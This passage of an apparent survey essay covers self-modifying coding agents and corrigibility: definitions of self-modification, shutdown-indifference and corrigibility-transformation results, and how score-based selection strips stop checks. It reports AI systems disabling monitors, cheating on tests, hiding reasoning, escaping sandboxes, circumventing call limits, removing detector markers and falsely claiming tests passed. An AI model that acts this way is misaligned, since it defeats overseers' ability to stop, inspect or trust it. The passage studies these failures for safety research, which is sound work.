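This means the update never moves a system into or out of the group that passes the test. If the property is "runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet", every edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run preserves it, so the whole family tree is one agent. If the property is "has the starting agent's `forward()` function", the line leading to the best agent stopped being the same agent at the first edit that changed that function. Perrier notes that systems of this kind hold their benchmark fixed, which gives all the versions something in common. He thinks the question has no unconditional answer once a system can also rewrite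 the tests that would identify it, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't do that.

Perrier says that people supply the continuity of ordinary software from outside, through version control, deployment procedures and institutional records. They can do the same for a self-improving agent. If a company replaces its coding agent with the highest-scoring descendant and gives it the old agent's account and tasks, then for the company's purposes its agent has changed itself. A descendant that stays unused in the archive is better called a successor.

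### Five criteria and eight cases

The objections rely on different definitions of self-modification, of which there are at least five. To state these exactly, suppose an agent with weights θ causes some change and then runs on weights θ′.

1. Changed weights: θ′ ≠ θ. This holds if training adjusts the old weights, and also if the agent starts calling another model.
2. Changed files: at least one file that belongs to the agent has new contents. A file belongs to the agent if the scaffold loads or runs it whatever the task.
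3. Changed behaviour: for at least one request x, with the overseers' switch either on or off, the agent's tool calls and answers y follow a different probability distribution than they would have without the change, P′(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). The distribution matters because an unchanged agent can also give different answers to the same request.
4. Persistence across runs: the change still has its effect in a run that starts with a fresh list of messages, without anyone making it again.
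5. Changed power of overseers: the overseers lose or gain some ability to stop the agent, inspect it or reverse what it has done to itself.

The table applies them to eight changes the example agent might make. For the log, suppose the loop in `agent.py` also records every command in a file the overseers read. For the fine-tuning call, suppose the agent submits its successful runs to a training service. The service keeps the old weights and provides the new ones under the model name that `agent.py` already uses.

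| Change | Weights | Files | Behaviour | Persists | Overseers' power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory note: these tests need a time zone setting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompt edit: reproduce a bug before fixing it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New tool: a test script saved in the calendar project | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changed retry loop: three tries where there was one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
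| Switch to a stronger model: new model name in `agent.py` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Child agent with a better edit tool in a copied repository | No | Child only | Child only | Yes | If the copy lacks the stop check |
| Removed log: `agent.py` stops recording commands | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning call: new weights under the old name | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

No case meets all five criteria. The removed log and the fine-tuning call differ on every criterion except persistence. Someone who defines self-modification as a change to the weights will therefore count the fine-tuning call but not the removed log, and someone who compares files will do the reverse.

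Persistence rules out none of the eight. It excludes only what disappears when a task ends, such as the growing list of messages, so it is a filter to use with another criterion. The answers for the memory note, the prompt edit and the retry loop match in every column, so none of the five criteria separates a recorded fact from an instruction, or an instruction from code.

The three-premise argument defines self-modification as a lasting change in the agent's behaviour. Deleting the stop check counts, because the agent then behaves differently when the switch is on. Removing the log doesn't count, because the agent still sends the same commands and gives the same answers. If "behaviour" included what the agent records, removing the log would count, but so would changing the log's date format.

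### Why the boundary isn't given

The second criterion requires a list of the agent's files, and the third requires a boundary between the agent and the situation it responds to. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why the world doesn't supply that boundary, using two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so nothing he does in the game can change him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same kinds of parts, so her actions can affect the machinery that produces them.

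Much of the theory of rational agents describes agents like Alexei. In Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, the agent's only contact with its environment is sending actions and receiving observations and rewards. The model doesn't include self-modification unless someone adds it. Demski and Garrabrant say that an embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, so it is unclear where she ends, and that she can improve herself because she is made of parts.

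A chat program with no tools is close to Alexei's situation, while the example agent is in Emmy's. `agent.py` is a text file on the same disk as `dates.py`, and the edit tool, one of the agent's ways of acting on the world, can rewrite the code that runs it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes two degrees of this kind of embedding. In the milder one, the agent and its environment share storage. In the stronger one, the environment also performs all of the agent's computations. An agent that rents its model fits both descriptions fairly well, since its files share a disk with its work and another company's servers compute every reply.

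In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring let the environment alter an agent's memory but assume that its code can't change. The two are harder to separate in a language-model agent, because a remembered fact and a standing instruction both reach the model as text in the same input, and the model may act on either.

Without an agreed boundary between the agent and its environment, the criteria give no single answer for the test script in the table. If the script is part of the agent, the agent now handles calendar bugs differently. If it is part of the project, only the folder has changed, and the agent responds to a folder containing the script just as it always would have. The files on disk are the same either way. Chen and colleagues put files in the environment by default but count a stored object as part of the agent's state once it can shape later decisions, so on their definition the script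 can become part of the agent while staying in the same place on disk. *SIA* goes further and lists the grader that scores the answers as a component of the agent, while most of the other systems keep it outside.

Copies raise the same difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots that run the same code and have had the same experiences. Whether each robot controls one body or both depends on where one draws the line around "yourself".

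Some boundaries may still be better than others, and people may not have to accept the one they find. Martin Monperrus, who has built a series of small coding agents, describes one whose harness runs on one computer while its tools for reading files, writing files and running commands act on another. Its writing tool can't reach its own loop unless the second computer can access the first. That puts the agent much closer to Alexei's position.

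### An edit, a tool and a successor doing the same job

Suppose we want the example agent to write three patches for each bug, test them and keep the best, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents learned to do. It could acquire this behavior in three ways.

The agent could edit the loop in `agent.py` to make three attempts at every bug report. It could instead save a script in the project that calls the model three times, runs the tests on each patch and prints the best one. Later runs would find the script and start it with the bash tool. Or it could copy its whole repository, change the loop in the copy, start the copy on each bug and pass on the answer. All three routes give a user who sends in a bug report the best of three patches at roughly the same cost, but only the first changes a file that belongs to the original agent.

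The stop switch works better on some routes than on others. The example loop checks the switch before each tool call and then waits for the tool to finish. The edited loop still checks it before every command. The copied agent checks the same switch, provided the copy kept that check. The script does all its work inside a single tool call, so if an overseer flips the switch two minutes into a forty-minute run, the agent doesn't stop until the run ends. The switch is therefore weakest on a route that leaves the agent's own code unchanged. The table lists "No" for a new tool because a script that only runs tests takes seconds.

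Writers on AI safety saw this equivalence long before language models could write scaffolds. Omohundro (2008) argued that a capable system would have reason to alter its runtime environment if that environment prevented it from modifying its own machine code. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given the same year, Omohundro (2009) considered giving a system an aversion to changing its own source code. He suggested that the system might get around this by building proxy agents to do the modified computations, or by adding an interpreted layer on top of its basic one and making its changes there. A language-model agent already has such a layer, because its fixed weights interpret prompts and notes that it can edit.

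Omohundro had in mind systems that want to improve and treat a prohibition as an obstacle. In the three-patch example, a coding agent needs no such motive, because saving a useful script is ordinary good practice. A section of Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute is headed "Implementing new capabilities does not require 'self modification'". Monperrus similarly writes of agents that "tool creation is itself a tool". An agent that can write and run programs doesn't need someone to build the right tool beforehand.

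The general reason, according to Demski and Garrabrant, is that an embedded agent's future self is, from the agent's point of view, just another part of the environment. An agent can improve by making tools, making successors or learning, and they see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same. The agent faces the same problem of trust in both cases. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study a self-modifying agent that sees its future versions this way. They show that naive reasoning can lead it to put off an important task forever, because each version has as good a reason as the last to leave the task to the next.

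The equivalence has limits. Demski and Garrabrant themselves say that an agent that builds another agent faces the problem of giving it the right goals more directly than an agent that relies on its future self. A copied repository that calls the same model inherits nearly everything from the original agent, but a new agent built around a different model may not. An edited loop also takes over the old agent's tasks and account at once, whereas a successor can run alongside the original, leaving two agents to stop, and a tool does nothing until something calls it.

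If tools count, though, it is hard to say what doesn't. When the agent corrects the leap-year rule in `dates.py`, the correction lasts and changes the commands it runs for later calendar requests. By the criteria of behaviour and persistence, the agent has modified itself in the course of ordinary work. Everitt and colleagues accept a similarly broad range. They mention a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock, and say that all such "self-modifications" end in a change to the agent's future policy.

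Defining self-modification by the means used, such as an agent editing its own files, misses tools and successors that do the same work. A definition based on lasting changes in behaviour is too broad, because it includes bug fixes and collisions. Someone who wants to know whether an agent is still under control would do better to ask whether a change affects that control, whether it comes through a file, a tool or a successor.

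### What each definition is good for

Whether the weights changed is the right criterion for questions about the model itself. The ceiling that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe, for example, applies to one set of weights. A developer's tests of a model's knowledge or tendencies also describe particular weights, so they stop being direct evidence when the agent runs on different weights.

A program can compare files exactly and with little compute. This suits an audit trail, because each difference has a time, an author and a text that people can read. But the comparison covers only the listed files, so it won't detect a new tool outside the list or a provider's change to a model's weights when the model's name stays the same.

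A change in behaviour matters to anyone relying on an earlier test of the agent, such as a customer who measured how often it breaks a build. It is the hardest of the five to check, because nobody can try every request and small differences are hidden by the variation between repeated runs of the same request.

Persistence helps people decide where to focus their attention. A bad instruction in the list of messages can do harm, but it disappears when the task ends, while the agent reads the same sentence in `memory.md` again every morning. Chen and colleagues base their account of safety on this difference, tracing how something the agent picked up once can keep influencing it in new settings.

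For corrigibility, the useful criterion is whether a change affects the overseers' power over the agent. The removed log and the forty-minute script reduce that power, and the time zone note doesn't. Applying this criterion doesn't require deciding where the agent ends, but people do need to know which abilities they have over the agent and check that those still work, which they can't do just by comparing files. Rewriting the scaffold is self-modification on any definition that treats the model and its scaffold as one agent, but most rewrites don't reduce the overseers' ability to correct the agent.

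## What corrigibility requires of an agent that can change itself

Soares and colleagues list four conditions for a corrigible agent. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps with them. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it, or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. An agent that meets this last condition creates other agents only if they are corrigible too.

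These conditions don't forbid an agent to change itself or require it to ask first. The example agent could rewrite every line of `agent.py` overnight and still meet the last condition, as long as the overseers' switch worked in the morning. Many people would want stricter conditions for an agent with write access to its own code.

### Preservation and authorisation

Overseers might make two separate demands of an agent that can change itself. The first, preservation, is that they can still correct the agent and shut it down, whatever it changes or builds. The second, authorisation, is that the agent doesn't change itself without their permission.

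An agent can meet the authorisation demand without meeting the preservation demand, or the reverse. If an overseer approves a 400-line rewrite without noticing that it removes the stop check, the change is authorised but breaks preservation. If an agent adds a time zone note to `memory.md` without asking, it breaks a strict authorisation rule, but the stop check still works.

Preservation depends less on what counts as the agent's "self" because it also covers subsystems. Flipping the switch has to stop the work whether the agent gets its three patches per bug from an edited loop, a saved script or a modified copy of itself. The forty-minute script fails that requirement even if it is not part of the agent.

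An authorisation rule has to say which changes need permission, so writing one raises the same difficulty as defining self-modification. A rule that listed the agent's own files would miss the script, while one that covered anything that alters later behaviour would require permission for the leap-year fix.

Preserving corrigibility also requires some boundaries. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has started constructing a building when someone presses its shutdown button. Letting go of the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling the half-finished building could keep parts of the agent running for days. Someone has to decide what a shutdown should stop, but they don't have to decide what counts as part of the agent.

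It is much easier to check whether someone authorised a change than whether correction will still work after it. Approval can be checked in a log, but checking that correction still works requires testing the new version, and a test covers only the situations people thought to try.

### Why indifference to shutdown isn't enough

Soares and colleagues show that an agent with no reason to resist shutdown won't necessarily preserve its shutdown code. They wanted a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also build only successors and subagents that obey shutdown commands, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

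In their model, the agent takes an action a, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Let U_N be the utility function for normal operation and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The correction f(a) makes the two outcomes equally good in expectation, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the button.

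Suppose the agent is writing new software and can include a stop check at a small cost:

| | Include the stop check | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f(a) | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the check. Because the correction compensates it for the full 1,000 points, doing so gains it one point whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain and however bad the failure to shut down, and they apply the result to an agent that rewrites its own source code.

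"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) considers it generally unsatisfactory to penalise an agent for building things that can't be shut down, because an agent that still has something to gain will look for harmful actions that the penalty's wording misses. Requiring the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else could also go wrong, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. The paper leaves open how much effort the agent should put into preserving that behaviour.

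Nobody writes a utility function like this into a language model, so the theorem doesn't predict what a model will do to `agent.py`. But it does undermine a common reassurance, because a model that would never resist shutdown may still remove the stop check to make its loop slightly faster.

### Agents that can change their own goals

Everitt and colleagues ask which changes an ideal agent would make to itself if it could make any change at any time. They distinguish policy modification, which changes how the agent will choose its actions, from utility modification, which changes what its later versions will value. They then compare three agents:

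| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee that a changed policy will act differently? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | It makes no difference | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its current one | No | Is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its current one | Yes | Makes only changes that keep it acting optimally by its original goal |

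In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1, the highest possible value. The hedonistic agent submits the command, and from then on it only needs to make sure that nobody restores the old function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to submitting it, because it expects to play the same moves either way. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win after the change. It treats the lost games as a reason not to submit the command, so it keeps its utility function.

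The result for realistic agents relies on strong assumptions. The agent starts with an optimal policy and knows what each modification would do. Neither its beliefs about the world nor the utility it assigns to events depends on its past modifications. To call its behaviour good, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the original utility function captures what people want. Under these conditions, designers don't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make useful changes such as speeding up its code.

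A realistic agent, like a Gödel machine, protects its original goal even if that goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will resist designers who try to correct it. If it is supposed to learn its values over time, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It would also have reason to delete a stop check that its overseers might use to interrupt work that serves its goal.

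Most scaffold edits are policy modifications in this sense. The closest equivalent to changing the utility function is a prompt edit that gives the model a different goal. A coding agent doesn't fit any of the three descriptions well, but the clearest parallel in practice is with the ignorant agent's accidental damage to itself. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna knew that it was editing its own harness, but it misjudged the effect of deleting old messages and made its results worse. The theorem about realistic agents assumes that such mistakes don't happen. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing that assumption an important next step.

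### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson tries to remove an agent's incentive to resist correction, for almost any goal, without making the agent worse at its task. In his running example, an agent on a grid has to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables these requests. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse requests, it takes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger a request. The designers want it to go straight to the target and shut down if asked.

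The corrigibility transformation has five steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost, where an update means a change of goal or a shutdown. Each action now includes a choice to accept or refuse, and a costly detour to block updates becomes pointless.
2. Calculate what each action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused updates.
3. Reward the agent by that amount for choosing the action, whether it accepts or refuses.
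4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.
5. Make the agent care only about this immediate reward, and give it after the agent chooses but before the action takes effect.

Written out, the new reward is

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses

where Q is the long-run value of action a in situation s under the original goal. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, and the tile requests a shutdown half the time:

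| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

The best choice is now to go straight and accept. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until the first update request. The proof excludes original goals that value the agent having one goal rather than another. The performance guarantee also assumes that an action's effects don't depend on the agent's goal at the time.

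The timing in the fifth step discourages deliberate self-modification. An agent might otherwise raise its reward by rewriting its goal or the part of its network that predicts Q. But the reward arrives before such a change takes effect, and the agent doesn't care about later rewards, so it gains nothing. According to Hudson, this remains true if training goes slightly wrong and the agent comes to value the reward itself. Ordinary self-improvement is still worthwhile, because a better edit tool raises the value of the action that creates it.

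In a gridworld test, the agent was supposed to block shutdown signals from an unauthorised source but accept those from the designated one. With the transformation, it usually did. Standard training almost never produced this behaviour, even with rewards for accepting updates or with acceptance written into the code. In a second test, the agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. The transformation again came closest to the intended behaviour, but large rewards for updates did about as well.

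Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. Their coding tasks had tests that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before they could submit any code if it detected an intention to cheat. The figures are averages across the models:

| | Told to pass the tests | Also told that they could disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
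|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models cheated as often as before, as expected, since the transformation keeps the original goal. But they almost completely stopped interfering with the monitor. This is good evidence that models can follow such a goal when a prompt spells it out, and weaker evidence about models without such a prompt. Hudson expects training with the transformed reward to work more reliably, but hasn't yet tested this on language models.

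The prompt-level version has an obvious weakness in a self-rewriting scaffold, because the agent can edit the prompt. The theory has a more serious gap. It discourages an agent from blocking updates when doing so takes effort or resources, but Hudson notes that it doesn't strictly discourage blocking them when it takes neither. He therefore advises developers to make the update channel at least slightly difficult to disrupt. But omitting two lines from a rewritten loop takes no extra effort and may even save time. Hudson also warns that an agent can prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect. This happens when a model rewrites the loop for speed and accidentally leaves out the shutdown check.

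An extension of the method covers agents that create other agents by penalising every action that would create an agent without the same property. It assumes the designers know which actions those are. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests penalising actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss a coding agent that copies its repository and leaves out the stop check, because copying files involves no training.

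### Five ranked objectives

Another approach makes safety a separate objective that always outweighs the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first argues that no single reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every setting. The difficult settings let the agent switch itself off, rewire its reward to a higher constant, or earn reward from outcomes that people consider catastrophic. He then replaces the single reward with five scores, in order of priority:

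1. Deference: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: leave the off switch as likely to work as before.
3. Truthfulness: send only true messages.
4. Low impact: leave a range of other goals as achievable as before.
5. Usefulness: do the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum whose weights are far enough apart that no gain in usefulness can outweigh a safety violation. If usefulness ranges from −1 to 1 and the smallest impact penalty is 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for approval then scores at least one point higher than acting without it, however useful acting would be.

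Nayebi proves that, for a single round, the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has as little impact as possible, and only then pursues the task. If the agent has learned the scores imperfectly, the bound on its chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors.

This design requires a person to approve every action, so nobody has to decide which actions are self-modifications. But approval protects people only if they think before giving it. In one of Nayebi's examples, a perfectly corrigible agent does harm because its overseer always agrees.

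The many-round version lets the agent create new agents, each specified by its source code, weights or prompt, which describes scaffold rewriting well. Nayebi defines creating an agent so that the new one inherits the five objectives. He doesn't prove that it will, and expects engineers to build this in. The 2026 workshop version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a term to the low-impact score that discourages the agent from changing its own objectives or their weights. The theorem therefore applies to systems that already protect the objectives from editing. If the agent could edit a file containing the objectives' weights, the proof wouldn't cover it after it changed them.

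The many-round proof also limits how much the agent can value future rewards. According to Nayebi, adjusting the weights is enough only if a reward at each step counts for less than a third as much as one at the step before. A reward five steps away then counts for less than half a percent as much as an immediate one. For more patient agents, he suggests capping the rewards.

When someone has altered an agent outside these rules, no program can determine in every case whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves this by describing an agent that misbehaves only if some arbitrary program eventually finishes. A checker that was always right about such agents would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Overseers can still check a limited number of steps, for example whether a new scaffold obeys the switch during its first thousand.

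### Staying teachable

An agent can obey its off switch and still be very hard to correct. Suppose overseers stop it, explain a mistake and restart it, and it repeats the mistake because the explanation never reached the part that makes decisions. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that testing a self-modifying agent's current behaviour is therefore not enough. They want it to remain teachable, meaning that after any sequence of permitted self-modifications it can still take in new human information and act on it.

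Their argument builds on what they call the utility–learning tension, in which a change that improves performance now may make later learning harder. They divide a learner into five parts: what it can represent, how it updates, how it decides which edits to accept, what it remembers, and what it treats as reward. They say that safety work concentrates on rewards and memory, but that an agent that controls the other three parts can make that work ineffective.

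In one example from Wang and colleagues, a learner receives both task rewards and human corrections. As it repeatedly edits its update rule, the weight on corrections shrinks towards zero while the weight on rewards stays high. The learner keeps improving at its task and looks competent, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. They call this structural incorrigibility because it needs no hostile motive.

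Too much capacity can also make correction ineffective. If overseers correct an agent thirty times for deleting a test file, an agent with enough capacity could memorise those thirty cases and keep deleting other test files. Learning theory can guarantee that a learner will generalise from its lessons only if its capacity is limited relative to the amount of data, and an agent can exceed that limit by modifying itself.

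Wang and colleagues support the argument with a small synthetic study, in which performance barely changed while corrections lost their effect. They don't claim to have validated the argument on deployed systems. Neural networks are known to lose some of their ability to learn during long training, which makes the concern plausible for agents that update their weights.

Rewriting a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer could retrain the model as easily as before. But the edits can stop a correction from reaching the model. The message-deleting routine that Luna wrote also removed users' requests on some tasks, and it could have deleted a user's instruction to leave the database alone. Overseers can still restore a scaffold easily if they keep a copy that the agent can't write to, whereas Wang and colleagues fear that a learner may pass a point after which more feedback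 doesn't reliably help.

Teachability combines the demands of authorisation and preservation. The agent's own decision layer or an outside lock determines which modifications are permitted, and preservation must hold for every sequence of permitted modifications. A lock that permits harmless-looking edits one at a time could still fail this standard if fifty of them together stopped corrections from getting through.

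### Incentives and selection by the outer loop

The formal results of Soares and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues, Hudson, and Nayebi concern an agent's incentives, meaning what it would choose given its goal and what it can foresee. In a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model writes the edits, but the outer loop uses scores to select which versions the search builds on. This process can remove a stop check even if the model is not trying to remove it.

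Selection can produce results that nobody intended. Soares and colleagues mention an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps those that score best, to design an oscillator. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The algorithm kept this design because it scored well, even though the circuit had no goals and the algorithm did no planning.

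The same can happen to a scaffold by drift. Suppose that each edit has a 2% chance of accidentally dropping the stop check, that nobody flips the switch during scoring, and that no later edit restores the check. After 50 edits, the chance that the check is still there is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If dropping the check also makes the agent slightly faster or lets it finish more tasks, versions without it will have more descendants, and the chance that the check survives will be even lower.

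If a benchmark never tests the shutdown switch, any change that raises the score counts as an improvement, even if it breaks the switch. Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent would similarly give up a working switch for any gain. The problem is worse if overseers sometimes stop agents during scored runs, because versions that ignore the switch then finish more tasks. The loop therefore favours agents that resist shutdown, even though no model tried to write one.

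A model with the right incentives would make fewer such mistakes, but it can't fully compensate for the loop. Suppose it writes twenty versions, and the highest-scoring one is the only one that accidentally drops the stop check. A greedy loop builds on that version. In the next round, a corrigible model might notice the damage and propose an edit that only restores the check, as Soares and colleagues' repair condition requires. Wei and colleagues' acceptance rule would almost certainly reject that edit, because the rule requires a measurable gain on the task and a working stop check provides none.

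The outer loop can also preserve a safeguard that the model isn't trying to keep. If the evaluator flipped the stop switch in some of its tests and failed every version that kept running, a version with no stop check would score badly whatever the model's goals. Whether a self-improving agent stays corrigible therefore depends on both what its builders measure and what the model would choose.

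## How safeguards get lost when edits are kept for their scores

An acceptance test based only on the score does not protect a safeguard that contributes nothing to that score. How long the safeguard lasts depends on how often accepted edits happen to remove it and on whether removing it raises the score.

### How long a stop check lasts

With a 2% chance of loss at each kept edit, the example agent's stop check had a 36% chance of surviving 50 edits. After 80 edits, the chance falls to 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

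| Chance that a kept edit drops the check | Check survives 6 edits | Check survives 80 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 97% | 67% |
| 2% | 89% | 20% |
| 5% | 74% | 2% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in its SWE-bench run, but the best one was only six edits from the starting agent. If the starting agent had a stop check and each edit had a 2% chance of removing it, the best agent would probably still have had it. An agent that kept one edit every night would accumulate 80 edits in a single line of descent in under three months.

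The 2% applies to edits that pass the test, which may be a different mix from those the model proposes. Let r be the share of proposed edits that drop the check, and suppose the test accepts these k times as often as other edits. Their share of the kept edits is

q = kr / (kr + 1 − r)

If the check doesn't affect how often versions pass, k is 1 and q equals r. But suppose the check takes time, so that versions without it finish more tasks and pass three times as often. With r at 2%, q rises to 5.8%, and the check has less than a 1% chance of surviving 80 edits. If the benchmark flipped the switch in some tasks, and versions without the check passed a tenth as often as versions with it, the check's chance of surviving would be about 85%.

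In practice, the risk varies from edit to edit, and rewriting the whole loop endangers the check far more than adding a sentence to the system prompt does. The calculation only shows how small risks add up. The actual rates have to be measured in experiments.

### Sandboxes and call limits in STOP

Zelikman and colleagues measured how often a model proposes removing a safeguard. They gave STOP's seed improver a sandbox, switched on by a setting in the improver's code, to restrict what a candidate program could do while the improver scored it. They collected 10,000 independent rewrites of the improver from each model and searched them for text that switched the sandbox off or ran code outside it. In a second version of the seed improver, they added a comment beside the setting instructing the model not to change it.

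| Seed improver | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.42% (0.31–0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) |
| Warning beside the setting | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) |

(The figures are the share of rewrites that avoided the sandbox, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.)

The rates were slightly higher with the warning, but the difference was not significant. When the models commented on removing the sandbox, they cited efficiency or a similar reason, and they mentioned nothing malicious in their plans.

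If 0.42% of kept edits dropped a safeguard, the safeguard would have a 71% chance of surviving 80 edits. This estimate is rough because the experiment counted proposed edits before any selection. The text search could also have missed subtler ways around the sandbox or flagged harmless code.

Selection did work against another of STOP's safeguards, the limits on how many times an improver could call the model and the scoring function. When the surrounding program didn't enforce these limits, most of the early improvers stayed within them anyway. But those that exceeded them scored better, so STOP selected them. This means k in the formula above was greater than 1, though Zelikman and colleagues don't say by how much. They responded by enforcing the limits in code outside the improver. In at least one later rewrite, GPT-4 tried to get around this by creating a new connection to the model with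 a larger allowance.

A mistake in the scoring code can also reward the wrong edits. STOP's first scoring function for the parity puzzle counted correct predictions and divided by the number of questions. When a program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, the comparison produced too many matches, and the "accuracy" came out at over 1,000%. Under an acceptance test based on this score, such a program would beat any that was scored correctly.

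### An agent that removed its detector's markers

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent raised its score by disabling part of the mechanism that checked it. The system's designers wanted to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from writing out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool, which it sometimes did when given a very long input. In one log, the model reported that six Django tests had passed when it had run none.

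Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to reduce these hallucinated tool calls, testing each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. The agent's code added special markers to the record of every real tool call. A detector outside the agent flagged any of these markers in Claude's own text, because they showed that Claude was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent earned one point for avoiding imitated calls and, if it earned that point, a second for using tools in every call to Claude, so the highest possible average was 2.

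One agent scored 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit replaced the markers with a differently structured record, despite an instruction not to change them. Claude could still make up tool calls, but the detector had no markers left to find. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising the score without solving the problem it was meant to measure. The runner-up scored 1.67 without objective hacking. The edits that produced this agent first improved the logging of tool calls, then tried remedies such as deleting made-up tool results from Claude's text.

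Removing the markers directly earned points, so random drift doesn't explain their loss. Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents and report that objective hacking was more frequent when they didn't. But hiding it wasn't enough, because the detector depended on markers in code that the agents could edit. This one documented hack shows that selecting edits for their scores can remove a safeguard, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

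### Safeguards that hide each other's loss

Many agents have several safeguards against the same harm, which makes it harder to notice when one disappears, even though having several seems safer than relying on one. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) found this in 411 self-improvement runs, where the scaffolds consisted of written rules and notes around a fixed model.

In one of their two test environments, an agent does jobs for a user in simulated apps such as Amazon and Gmail, with notes that contain login details. In some tasks, the login in the notes belongs to someone else. Four rules are meant to stop the agent from using it. So and colleagues tried every combination of the rules with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

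| Rules in place | Tasks with misuse |
|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| Only owner labels: each note begins with its owner's name | 0% |
| Only matching: use a login from the notes only if it matches the requester's own | 0.8% |
| Only caution: never act on another person's account | 16.7% |
| Only an account check: after logging in, check whose account it is | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

(The figure for the account check is too high, because the scoring counts the check itself as misuse.)

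So and colleagues call a scaffold protected if misuse is at most 5%. Its margin is the smallest number of further deletions that would push misuse above 5%. If h(T) is the misuse rate with the set of rules T, then

m(T) = the fewest rules whose removal from T leaves a set T′ with h(T′) > 0.05

The full set of safeguards has a margin of 2. Removing either the owner labels or the matching rule leaves misuse below 1%, but removing both raises it to 5.8%. The study calls a deletion "masked" if the scaffold is protected both before and after it. Each acceptance test used 40 tasks, about four of which contained someone else's login. Checking those four for new misuse would reveal a typical masked deletion only about 6% of the time.

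Most runs were stress tests. In each of eight rounds, a program deleted one of the remaining rules at random, and the deletion stayed only if it passed an acceptance test. The table compares six of the ten acceptance tests, with six runs each. The last column shows results for the weaker model Qwen3-30B using the final scaffolds.

| Acceptance test | Keeps the edit if | Runs that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
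|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | It solves more tasks than before | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Split-half | It does better on one half of the tasks and no worse on the other | 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 37% |
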